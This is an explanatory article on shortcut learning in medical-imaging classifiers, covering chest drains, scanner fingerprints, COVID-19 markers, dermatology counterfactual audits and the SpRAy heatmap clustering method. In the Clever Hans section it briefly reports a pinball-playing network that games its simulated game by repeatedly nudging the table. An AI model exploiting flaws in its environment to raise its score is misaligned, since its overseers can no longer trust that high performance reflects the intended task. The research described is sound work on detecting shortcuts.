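*Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) reported an AUC of 0.994 for a model trained at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. When Badgeley and colleagues applied the same kind of matching to the model's test results, it scored 0.99 on both a random selection and the fully matched set.

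The two models differed in several ways that could explain this. The Adelaide team had about 5,000 fracture images for training, compared with 572 at Mount Sinai, and trained the whole network on them. A separate network first found the hip joint and cropped the image around it, which kept fine detail and removed the edges where markers and text often appear. A radiologist also corrected doubtful labels, which raised the accuracy of the test labels from about 95% to over 99.9%. At Mount Sinai, the program that read the notes counted a fracture anywhere in the image, and some of those fractures may not have been visible on the X-ray. With so many differences, nobody can tell which ones protected the Adelaide model.

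The test of the Adelaide model was also easier, because its data included fewer variables to match on. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports that the exact scanner models were missing from the data, so nobody could match on the cue that was clearest in the Mount Sinai images. Still, the scanner alone could give an AUC of 0.99 only if it separated nearly all the fractures from nearly all the other images, which is implausible for a hospital that used a wide variety of machines. In the same study, the model had an AUC of 0.980 on 81 images from Stanford, but the decision threshold chosen in Adelaide did not carry over well. In the Adelaide reader test, the model made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease.

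### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Treatment can leave cues too. In a *pneumothorax*, or collapsed lung, air collects in the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on later X-rays. Many of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show patients who already have a drain.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied Zech's public reproduction of CheXNet, which was trained on NIH images. A radiologist reviewed the images the model got wrong and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax image in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77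 for cases without one.

The overall AUC of 0.87 had concealed this gap. The team calls the general problem *hidden stratification*, where a dataset contains unlabelled subgroups and a good average hides poor results in one of them. The published figures don't fit together exactly. If 80% of cases had drains and all three AUCs used the same negative images, the overall AUC would be about 0.91. The negative images probably differed, but the gap between the two groups is too wide for this to matter much.

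A low score in a subgroup does not by itself prove that a model uses a shortcut. The same team divided the Adelaide fractures into types and found that the model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see. Collapsed lungs without drains could also be harder to see, for example because they are smaller.

Patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax provide a better test. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a classifier's confidence in pneumothorax was consistently higher when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition. In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues tested two algorithms trained on public data on a separate set of 6,434 X-rays. The better one had an AUC of 0.765 for pneumothorax on one side of the chest. This rose to 0.875 when the positive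 cases had tubes and a large pneumothorax and the negative cases had no tubes. When only the negative cases had tubes, both algorithms could no longer tell the groups apart. The AUC also varied with the size of the pneumothorax, from 0.722 for those under 1 cm to 0.818 for those over 2 cm, but size alone can't explain why both algorithms failed when only the negative cases had tubes.

### Why an external test can miss the drain

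A detector that responds only to chest drains would have an AUC of 0.875 in a hospital where 80% of patients with a pneumothorax and 5% of other patients have a drain. Another hospital that treats the condition in the same way will have similar proportions, so the detector would have a similar AUC there and pass an external test. For patients with an untreated pneumothorax, its AUC would be 0.475, because it would give them the same score as most patients without the condition and a lower score than those who have a drain for some other reason.

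The real models scored 0.77 on untreated cases, so they used more than the drain. But the example explains how a cue can be reliable across hospitals and still fail where the tool is needed. Whether a patient with pneumothorax has a drain depends on the stage of care, and an emergency department needs a diagnosis before anyone has inserted one. The American College of Radiology (ACR) describes a tool that moves suspected pneumothorax cases up a radiologist's reading queue, and recommends giving higher priority to those without a drain. A detector that relied on drains would tend to give those cases lower priority.

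More detailed labels may help. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. Its AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without drains. It dropped most, to 0.968, among patients who were not upright. Of the groups tested, only this one had no label of its own in training, but a pneumothorax is also harder to see in these patients.

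This is good evidence that the system could detect a pneumothorax without a drain in the image. It is weaker evidence that drains didn't influence the system, because the test that excluded patients with drains also excluded the negative cases that had them. Pairs of an untreated pneumothorax and a negative case with a drain made up only about 3% of the pairs used to compute the overall AUC, so even a serious failure on them would hardly have lowered the AUC. The test images also came from the same population as the training images, and most of the researchers worked for the system's maker.

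Research is still complicated by the NIH collection's treated patients, because some of its positive pneumothorax labels belong to images taken after treatment. Partly for this reason, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, repeats its main experiment on a second collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

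### Beer, beans and scanner fingerprints

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which the X-rays could not plausibly show (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). They used over 25,000 X-rays (Popular Science, *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*) and report AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

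The researchers attribute the predictions to cues such as the X-ray equipment and the clinical site. Diet can vary from place to place, so recognising the site could help a model predict it. Sex and weight may also contribute, since they can affect both a knee's appearance and a person's drinking habits. The team tried to remove the cues, with little success. Hill said that when they stopped a model from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored.

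Using scanners of the same model does not solve the problem either. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue produces as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found that four scanners of the same model each had their own pattern of noise, laser energy or faulty sensors. The team then used two of the scanners to image the calves of 295 people, about half of whom had narrowed leg arteries. After the team corrected the known faults, a network could still identify the scanner with an AUC of 1.0, or 0.98 when it received only a patch 3 mm square, about 1% of the image. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

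The disease was about equally common among people imaged on each scanner, so the scanner was of little use as a cue in the original data. The researchers created a link between scanner and disease by choosing which images to train on. In one experiment the correlation was 0.5, which, with groups of equal size, means that three-quarters of the patients came from one scanner and three-quarters of the healthy volunteers from the other. The resulting classifier did well on test images with the same link or a stronger one, but its AUC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. Bias was evident even at a correlation of 0.25. A classifier trained without the link had a stable AUC throughout.

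Bender and colleagues also averaged heatmaps over the test images. As the link grew stronger, the highlighted areas spread to the region above the skin, which contains no sign of the disease. They could recognise this as scanner noise because they had already studied where the noise appeared.

The two scanners were different versions of the same model, which may explain some of the difference between them. The researchers did not test whether a single scanner could cause the same problem, but they warn that it could as its sensors wear out, if a study enrolled its healthy volunteers and patients at different times.

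### The need for a recorded variable

Matching and subgroup tests require a variable that someone has recorded and thought to check. The Mount Sinai team could match on the scanner because the image files recorded it. The department was missing for 8,005 of their images, about a third, so they had to treat "missing" as a separate category. *Slicing Through Bias* had drain labels only for the positive cases in the NIH collection, so it could not examine negative cases with drains there. Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public X-ray collections contain no information about hospital process or how staff took the images.

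An incomplete list of variables matters most when a model passes. If the score falls to chance on a matched test set, the model probably depended on the matched variables or on something closely tied to them, even if the list left others out. But a model that keeps its score may still depend on variables that aren't on the list, because the test only rules out dependence on the listed ones.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding subgroups to test. An expert can list and label them in advance, but may leave out the one that matters. A reviewer can look for patterns in the model's mistakes, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may not notice a rare or unfamiliar one. A program can group images by the model's internal features and compare the groups' error rates. When the team tried this on the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the group with more errors had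 drains, compared with 84% in the group with fewer. Someone would still have had to examine the two groups to notice the drains. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method barely separated the subgroups the team already knew about.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies another difficulty with grouping images by a network's internal features. Training encourages the network to discard variation that does not help with its task, so these features may not separate images by a property that causes errors, such as a subtle difference in how a scanner recorded them. A cue that the model relies on should be easier to find by grouping, because the model has to keep it to use it.

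## COVID-19 on chest X-rays: a case where explanations helped

The COVID-19 pandemic provides the best evidence that an explanation method can point to a cue nobody has thought to check. Many teams trained networks to recognise the disease on chest X-rays and reported excellent scores, but a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for this lack.

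In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a network of this kind and investigated what it relied on, using heatmaps, then images altered by a generative network, then manual edits.

### One source for each label

In many well-known studies, the positive images came from GitHub-COVID, an online collection of X-rays taken mostly from figures in scientific articles, and the negative images came from the NIH collection or a set derived from it. The team built Dataset I this way. For Dataset II, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts, they took both kinds of image from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained a DenseNet-121, the design Zech and colleagues used in their pneumonia study, on each dataset and tested it on the other.

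| Training data | Negative images | Positive images | AUC, internal test | AUC, external test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | NIH (112,120) | GitHub-COVID (312) | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | PadChest, one Valencia hospital (96,270) | BIMCV-COVID-19+, several hospitals in the region (1,596) | 0.995 | 0.70 |

In Dataset II, a rule that classified images only by the collection they came from would have an AUC of exactly 1.0. In Dataset I, its AUC would be 0.9996, because GitHub-COVID also contains 96 images without COVID-19. Internal scores of 0.99 are therefore no evidence that the networks could recognise the disease. On the external tests, the networks' advantage over guessing fell by at least half.

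*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave's doctoral thesis (2024), contains a fuller version of the study. It covers ten models, including three that other teams had designed for COVID-19. None scored above 0.80 on an external test, and simpler models did no better.

The difference in labels explains little of the drop. An X-ray printed in an article probably shows visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Valencia patients counted as positive because of a laboratory test, whatever their lungs looked like. But when the team counted only the Valencia images in which a radiologist had seen possible signs of the disease, the external AUC rose from 0.70 to just 0.74.

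### Heatmaps of markers, corners and lungs

The team made their heatmaps with a method called Expected Gradients, which compares an X-ray with many reference images, in this case negative ones from the training data. It blends each reference gradually into the X-ray and measures how strongly the network's output reacts to each pixel along the way:

*score of a pixel = average of (its value in the X-ray − its value in the reference) × (change in output per unit change in that pixel, measured at the blended image)*

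The scores are averaged over many references and many degrees of blending. They explain why the output for this X-ray differs from the typical output for a negative one.

Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, as they should. But many also highlighted the markers for left and right, whose style differed between the positive and negative collections. In images from GitHub-COVID, they highlighted arrows that authors had added for readers. On one positive X-ray, the most strongly highlighted areas were the bottom corners, and on another the only highlighted area was the diaphragm, the muscle below the lungs.

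The team tested whether the highlighted pixels mattered by replacing the most strongly highlighted tenth of the pixels in 100 images with those of an average positive image. This changed the output significantly more than replacing the same number of random pixels. The heatmaps were therefore informative about where the network was sensitive, but they could not show which property of a highlighted area mattered. A highlighted corner could reflect a marker, the patient's position or the brightness of the background.

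### Images altered by a generative network

A generative network can show what would have to change in a negative X-ray to make it look positive. DeGrave and colleagues used a *CycleGAN*, which learns to convert images between two groups without needing before-and-after pairs. It consists of four networks that learn together:

1. One generator alters negative X-rays to look positive, and another alters positive X-rays to look negative.
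2. For each group, a discriminator receives real and altered images and learns to tell them apart. The generators learn to produce images that the discriminators mistake for real ones.
3. Each altered image also goes through the opposite generator, which should restore the original. Training penalises any difference between the restored image and the original, pixel by pixel. This discourages the generators from replacing the patient with a different one.

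The generators made the lungs cloudier when converting an image to positive and clearer when converting it to negative, which matches what radiologists look for. They also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

The COVID-19 classifier isn't used in this training, so the altered images show how the two groups of X-rays differ, but the classifier might ignore any one of those differences. To test whether the classifiers respond to the alterations, the team ran them on the altered images. Measured against the original labels, the AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for Dataset I and from 0.995 to 0.11 for Dataset II, so the alterations usually changed the classifiers' diagnosis.

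The generators altered enough to reverse most of the classifiers' answers, but this doesn't establish DeGrave's conclusion that they altered nearly everything the classifiers used. A classifier that relied mainly on markers would also reverse its answers if the generator changed the markers and left a dozen lesser cues alone. A generator can also miss a difference that its discriminator doesn't detect. The result also doesn't show which of the simultaneous changes reversed the answers.

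### Moving a marker by hand

Editing one feature at a time avoids this problem. The team swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the classifier's output as log odds, a scale on which 0 means a probability of 50%. The negative image's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a COVID-19 probability of about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%. The marker had a large effect on both scores, but the classifier clearly used other information as well.

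Pasting a patch into an image makes it unnatural, which might change any network's output. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few of these swaps had as large an effect as swapping the marker. They repeated the experiment on 20 randomly chosen X-rays with markers. In all 20, swapping the marker had a larger effect than the average random swap.

The heatmaps often highlighted the shoulders in positive images, where they tended to lie at the upper edge, but not in negative images, where they lay slightly lower. To test whether this position affected the prediction, the team made a second edit, copying the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners. The estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%, and the heatmap now highlighted the shoulders. The effect also held in a random sample of 20 negative images.

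Explanations are most useful when they point to a shortcut that people might not think of, as the heatmaps did here. A radiologist asked to list possible shortcuts might well have named the markers, which Zech and colleagues had already reported, but would have been less likely to name the height of the shoulders. The edit then confirmed that the model used shoulder height.

### What came first

The researchers had reason to expect shortcuts before they examined any heatmaps. They had chosen which earlier studies to reproduce partly by looking for datasets in which source and diagnosis coincided. DeGrave describes the external test, which the models failed, as the first experiment and the search for specific shortcuts as the next step.

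Several other groups used heatmaps without either prompt. They had trained COVID-19 classifiers on similarly divided data, and they published heatmaps for one to three X-rays each and reported no sign of a shortcut. The COVID-Net team, whose design was one of the three specialised models, published three heatmaps. When DeGrave and colleagues retrained that design, it also had a large gap between its internal and external scores. The comparison is imperfect, because the earlier groups used different heatmap methods and may have examined more images than they published. DeGrave and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of many images, but warn that doing so rigorously takes a lot of work and may require medical knowledge.

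The heatmaps were also poor at revealing cues spread across the whole image, such as the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. The team had to use patient records and separate networks to investigate these two. Networks of the same design could identify both with AUCs of at least 0.949, even on external data.

The beam direction could have hurt the external scores. Front-to-back images made up 26% of GitHub-COVID and 40% of the NIH collection, but in Valencia they made up 58% of the positive images and 5% of the negative ones. The relation a network learned from one dataset would therefore be reversed in the other.

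Men were more common in the COVID-19 collection of each dataset, so sex was a stable cue, and an external test could miss a model's reliance on it, as with chest drains. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from recognising the disease, since half was lost in external tests and stable cues could account for part of the rest. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much came from the disease. The proportions of men and women imply that sex alone gives an AUC of only about 0.54 in either dataset. The patient's position may have contributed more, but nobody separated its effect from that of the disease.

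### Removing the shortcuts

The cues were hard to remove even once they were known. The team cropped every X-ray to its central 75%, which cut off the markers, and retrained the networks, but external scores did not improve. The networks probably relied on other cues instead, such as the size of the heart's outline or the texture of the image.

Better data helped more. The team assembled Dataset III, with positive and negative images from the same Valencia hospitals and the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as Dataset II. The network trained on it scored 0.79 internally and 0.80 on Dataset I, compared with 0.995 and 0.70 for the network trained on Dataset II. The better model therefore had a much lower internal score. From the heatmaps, the team judged that the new network depended less on shortcuts in 19 of 21 randomly chosen images. In the other two, it gave more weight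 to a gas bubble in the stomach and to a medical device.

Researchers can also check the data for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one kind of cue. If one of these networks can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. As with matching, finding no shortcut rules out only the cues that someone thought to look for.

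### Dermatologists describe what changed

Members of the same group later designed an audit that did not begin with a list of suspected cues. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, examined five systems for distinguishing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless look-alikes:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier that its makers had compared to dermatologists
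- ModelDerm 2018, an academic system whose later version received approval in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- a smaller rebuild of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition, called SIIM-ISIC

They produced counterfactual images with a generator. Unlike in the COVID-19 study, the classifier was used to train the generator. The generator receives a photograph and a target classifier output, such as a melanoma score between 0.9 and 1. Training rewards it for making a realistic image that brings the classifier's score close to the target and from which a second pass can restore the original.

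An earlier version of this method compared altered images with real images that had received the target score. This encouraged the generator to copy anything typical of those images, including features the classifier ignored. The team instead compared altered images with real images of every kind, so a change would help the generator only if it affected the classifier. They also weakened the penalty for failing to restore the original image until the changes were large enough to see. How much an image changes therefore depends on the researchers' settings as well as the classifier.

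For each photograph, two dermatologists independently compared a version the classifier classified as benign with one it classified as malignant. They did not know which version was which or which system was involved. At first they described the differences in their own words. The team later made a menu of common descriptions but still allowed new ones.

The most frequent difference was how dark the lesion was. All five systems nearly always treated darker lesions as more suspicious, which is reassuring because dermatologists do the same. The dermatologists also noted differences in the surrounding skin, including its pinkness, hair, brown spots and texture. DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma rated them as more malignant. In *More than skin deep* (2024), a report from the Allen School at DeGrave's university, DeGrave explains that pinkness could come from an image's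 lighting or colour balance.

The researchers tested the pinkness finding by shifting the colours of all 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Each system's scores moved in the direction expected from the counterfactual images. The largest average change, in DeepDerm, was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers couldn't reliably edit most other features separately, so the evidence about hair or skin texture rests mainly on the generated images.

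Some of these cues may not be shortcuts. Brown spots can be a sign of sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, and hair may indicate where on the body a lesion is. Dark skin in an altered image could represent skin tone, shadow or a camera setting, and the generator may mix them. The audit can also miss patterns that people can't describe and features that rarely appear in the photographs.

The dermatologists needed about 30 minutes for every 20 pairs. With 192 photographs and five systems, there were 960 pairs, or about 24 hours of work for each dermatologist, plus the time they spent rejecting badly generated images. The team also trained ten generators, one for each system and type of photograph, and each took between a week and a month on a graphics processor. This much work is reasonable for a product meant for thousands of patients, but it is a lot to ask of everyone who reuses a model.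 The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which the makers of some other prominent systems refused to provide.

The approach is spreading to other kinds of medical image. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, to explain AI models used in pathology.

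### Surgical ink

When someone already suspects that a model relies on a particular cue, testing it directly takes much less work. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether this ink affected a melanoma classifier approved for the European market. They compared the classifier's output before and after marking the skin. The ink raised the melanoma scores and caused more false alarms.

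The study covered 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, according to M3 India's summary (2019). Heatmaps linked the extra false alarms to the blue markings, supporting a conclusion the comparison had already established.

### Hiding the part that matters

A masking test requires less prior suspicion of a specific shortcut, because the tester only has to know where the disease should appear. If a model still works with that region hidden, it must be using something else. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest and to photographs of the back of the eye. They trained networks on full images, on images without the relevant region and on images of that region alone.

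Networks trained on X-rays with a black rectangle over the lungs and everything between them still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74. A formula that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60. A radiology resident who examined a sample of images with the lungs hidden identified only 2 of the 35 findings present. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible because the mask covered only the lungs.

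These results show that cues exist outside the lungs, but a network trained on full images might not use them. To test this, the researchers gave masked images to the networks trained on full ones. For all five findings, these networks did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs, and some scored no better than guessing on the lung-only images. This is strong evidence that they used the surroundings. The exact scores need caution, though, because the networks had seen nothing like two lung shapes on black in training, and the mask can cut off signs of disease at the lungs' edges.

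The eye photographs gave a different result, and by the standard of the chest X-ray test, the glaucoma networks looked sound. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for it at the *optic disc*, where the nerve leaves the eye, by comparing the disc with the *cup*, a hollow at its centre. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on a collection of 1,345 photographs. With the disc hidden, the AUC was 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask. With only the disc visible, it was 0.78, higher than the 0.68 for full images.

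But a network could also use the size of the whole disc, which is not itself a sign of glaucoma. To test this, the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc only in the glaucoma images. The AUC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, which shows that the network responded to the size of the visible area. This does not prove that networks trained on full photographs use disc size to detect glaucoma, because they are never given discs cut out along the edge. The concern is still serious, since disc size varies between populations and the shortcut could fail more often for groups that are rare in the training data.

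The researchers also made heatmaps for the network trained on full photographs, which highlighted the optic disc and the edges of the eye, where the three cameras in the collection left different traces. The heatmap would look much the same whether the network used the disc's size or the cup's share of the disc, because both are visible in the same pixels. A doctor would still take the highlighted disc as a good sign.

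## Horse photographs with a copyright tag, and automated searches for shortcuts

Several methods now partly automate the search for patterns across many heatmaps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best known of these and examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007. Researchers had used this benchmark for years. It contains 9,963 photographs in 20 categories, including horses, cars and aeroplanes. One classifier was a pretrained neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches.

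Both classifiers recognised horses well in the benchmark's own test. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider. For some photographs, however, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which was distinctive of that category. Apparently nobody had noticed, since few people look through thousands of benchmark images.

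The researchers confirmed the finding by editing photographs. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's horse score fell sharply, while the network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The researchers also examined a network that played a pinball video game at above human level. After long training, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the flippers, so the researchers watched it play. They saw it move the ball to a high-scoring switch and then nudge the table so that the ball rolled over the switch again and again. A real pinball table would tilt and end the turn, so the strategy works only in the software where the network learned it.

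### How relevance propagation works

The heatmaps came from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which divides a model's output score among the pixels of the input. It starts with the score for one class, such as "horse", and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it shares out a neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

*relevance of neuron i = sum over all neurons j that i feeds into of (contribution of i to j ÷ total contributions to j) × relevance of j*

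Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 9 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons in the layer below. The first gets 6 of that relevance and the second gets 3. A neuron that feeds into several others gets a share from each, and its relevance is the sum of those shares. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the original output.

The result therefore accounts for the score itself, whereas simpler methods measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Some scores can be negative. In a classifier that Delzer and Bender trained to tell smiling from unsmiling faces, for example, a bold watermark counted against "not smiling" even when the mouth counted in favour of it.

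### From single heatmaps to clusters

*Spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, sorts large numbers of these heatmaps into groups:

1. It computes a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse photographs.
2. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and removes unimportant detail.
3. It measures how similar the heatmaps are and links similar ones in a network, or graph. One common measure is close to 1 for nearly identical heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones.
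4. It calculates a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the graph. If the heatmaps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump suggest how many distinct groups there are.
5. A person views examples from each group, works out what they have in common and decides whether it is a legitimate basis for the answer.

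SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups. One centred on a horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two centred on the source tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones.

The researchers had already seen the tag in individual heatmaps, but SpRAy found a new shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of other photographs. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and SpRAy found a group of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted it. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this cue when they went through heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye.

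Clustering doesn't require a list of cues, so it can find one that nobody suspected, as long as the model's reliance on it leaves a similar pattern in many heatmaps. Its advantage over viewing heatmaps at random is greatest for uncommon cues. Someone who views ten random horse heatmaps has an 89% chance of seeing one from a tagged photograph. If a cue appears in only 1% of images, the chance is below 10%, and reaching 95% would take about 300 heatmaps. In a collection of 1,000 images, that cue would produce ten similar heatmaps, which might stand out as a group.

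However, SpRAy compares heatmaps by position, so a watermark that moved around would probably end up in several clusters, as Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. The horse tag's split into two clusters is consistent with this objection. Hinns and Martens instead use a second model to divide each image into named parts, such as "mane" or "watermark", and average the heatmap scores for each name.

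They tested this on horse and zebra photographs after adding watermarks to random corners of the zebra images. "Watermark" had the highest average score, 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for "mane". They also used photographs of actions that usually take place in one setting, such as climbing on rock walls. But a cue appears in the table only if the second model recognises it as a named part. For some experiments, the researchers asked ChatGPT for twelve likely parts of each class and edited the lists themselves, which again requires guessing what might matter.

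### A harder test of SpRAy

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five datasets in which they knew the cue. They made two versions of every dataset except Follicles, which was too small to resample. Each version had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the *symmetric* version, the cue matched the class in 98% of images, leaving ten exceptions in each class. In the *asymmetric* version, one class had ten exceptions and the other was evenly split. The aim was to recover each image's cue value.

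| Dataset | Task | Cue | Origin of the link | Versions with usable SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | Planted | 2 of 2 |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | Planted | 1 of 2 |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Sex | Natural, strengthened by selection | 0 of 2 |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast of one of two hospitals | Natural colours, link made by selection | 1 of 2 |
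| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Size of the follicle | Natural | 1 of 1 |

SpRAy was nearly perfect on Squares but failed on four of the nine versions. Even "usable" labels could be poor. In the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling, only 6 of the 30 images SpRAy assigned to one of the groups of exceptions belonged there.

The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy's original example was a tag in the corner. But the horse tag was either present or absent, whereas every face had a watermark that varied only in opacity. Sex is harder still, because a model can infer it from many features, such as hairstyle, beard and make-up, and no single area of the heatmap corresponds to it. Ten exceptions may also differ too much to form a group.

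The researchers needed considerable knowledge to get even these results. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. They also tried many settings, including which network layer to take the heatmaps from. A middle layer worked best for Squares, and one of the last layers for most other datasets. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have reproduced these results.

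SpRAy also grouped images by features the researchers had not intended. In Camelyon17, it separated out images with a black bar, which happened to occur in only one class. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these groupings as failures because they did not match the intended cue. For someone looking for unknown cues, these groupings could be the most useful results of the experiment, but nobody tested whether the models relied on the bar or the background.

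### What wrong labels do to repairs

Many methods for repairing a model need to know which training images are the exceptions. Delzer and Bender compared five repairs, four of which need these group labels:

- *Deep feature reweighting* retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.
- *Group DRO* trains the whole network further, giving more weight to groups with many errors.
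- *P-ClArC* finds a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue and removes it.
- *RR-ClArC* trains the network further and penalises it for responding to that direction.

The fifth, *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), alters images until the model changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If only the cue has changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its old label. The last three methods use explanation techniques.

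The table gives the average percent accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue, for the versions where SpRAy produced usable labels. In each pair, the first figure is for true group labels and the second is for SpRAy's labels.

| Dataset | Before repair | Deep feature reweighting | RR-ClArC | CFKD (no group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
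| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

Explanation-based repairs generally did better than the alternatives. With true labels, one of them had the highest average accuracy in eight of the nine versions, and in six of those it was CFKD. The exception was the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where CFKD did not help.

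SpRAy's labels usually made the repairs less effective. On CelebA Smiling, the gain from RR-ClArC shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and on Follicles the repaired model was worse than the original. P-ClArC was more robust and improved the model in all five cases.

Besides the wrong training labels, the validation data also caused problems. In every dataset except Follicles, it contained just two images from each group of exceptions, so a single image could move the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. The researchers had to use this score to choose among many candidate repairs. On CelebA Smiling, one of the top 20 RR-ClArC candidates would have worked about as well as the best repair with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led them to choose a worse one. Noise in the validation scores probably also explains why SpRAy's labels sometimes did better than the true ones.

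The comparison somewhat favours CFKD, which Bender helped to develop. Its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for an expert who can classify even unusual images correctly. Deep feature reweighting had to reuse the network's training images, although its developers recommend separate ones. CFKD doesn't require group labels, but it still needs a reliable teacher.

### Starting from the model's mistakes

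In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts in a model's internal features. Suppose a classifier misses a waterbird photographed on land. The bird's own features are in the picture, so the classifier probably lacked the watery background it had come to rely on. The method looks for such missing evidence in three steps:

1. It cuts small patches from images that the model assigned to one class and breaks down the model's internal responses to them into about ten recurring patterns, called concepts. Each response is a sum of concepts, so a concept can add evidence but never subtract it.
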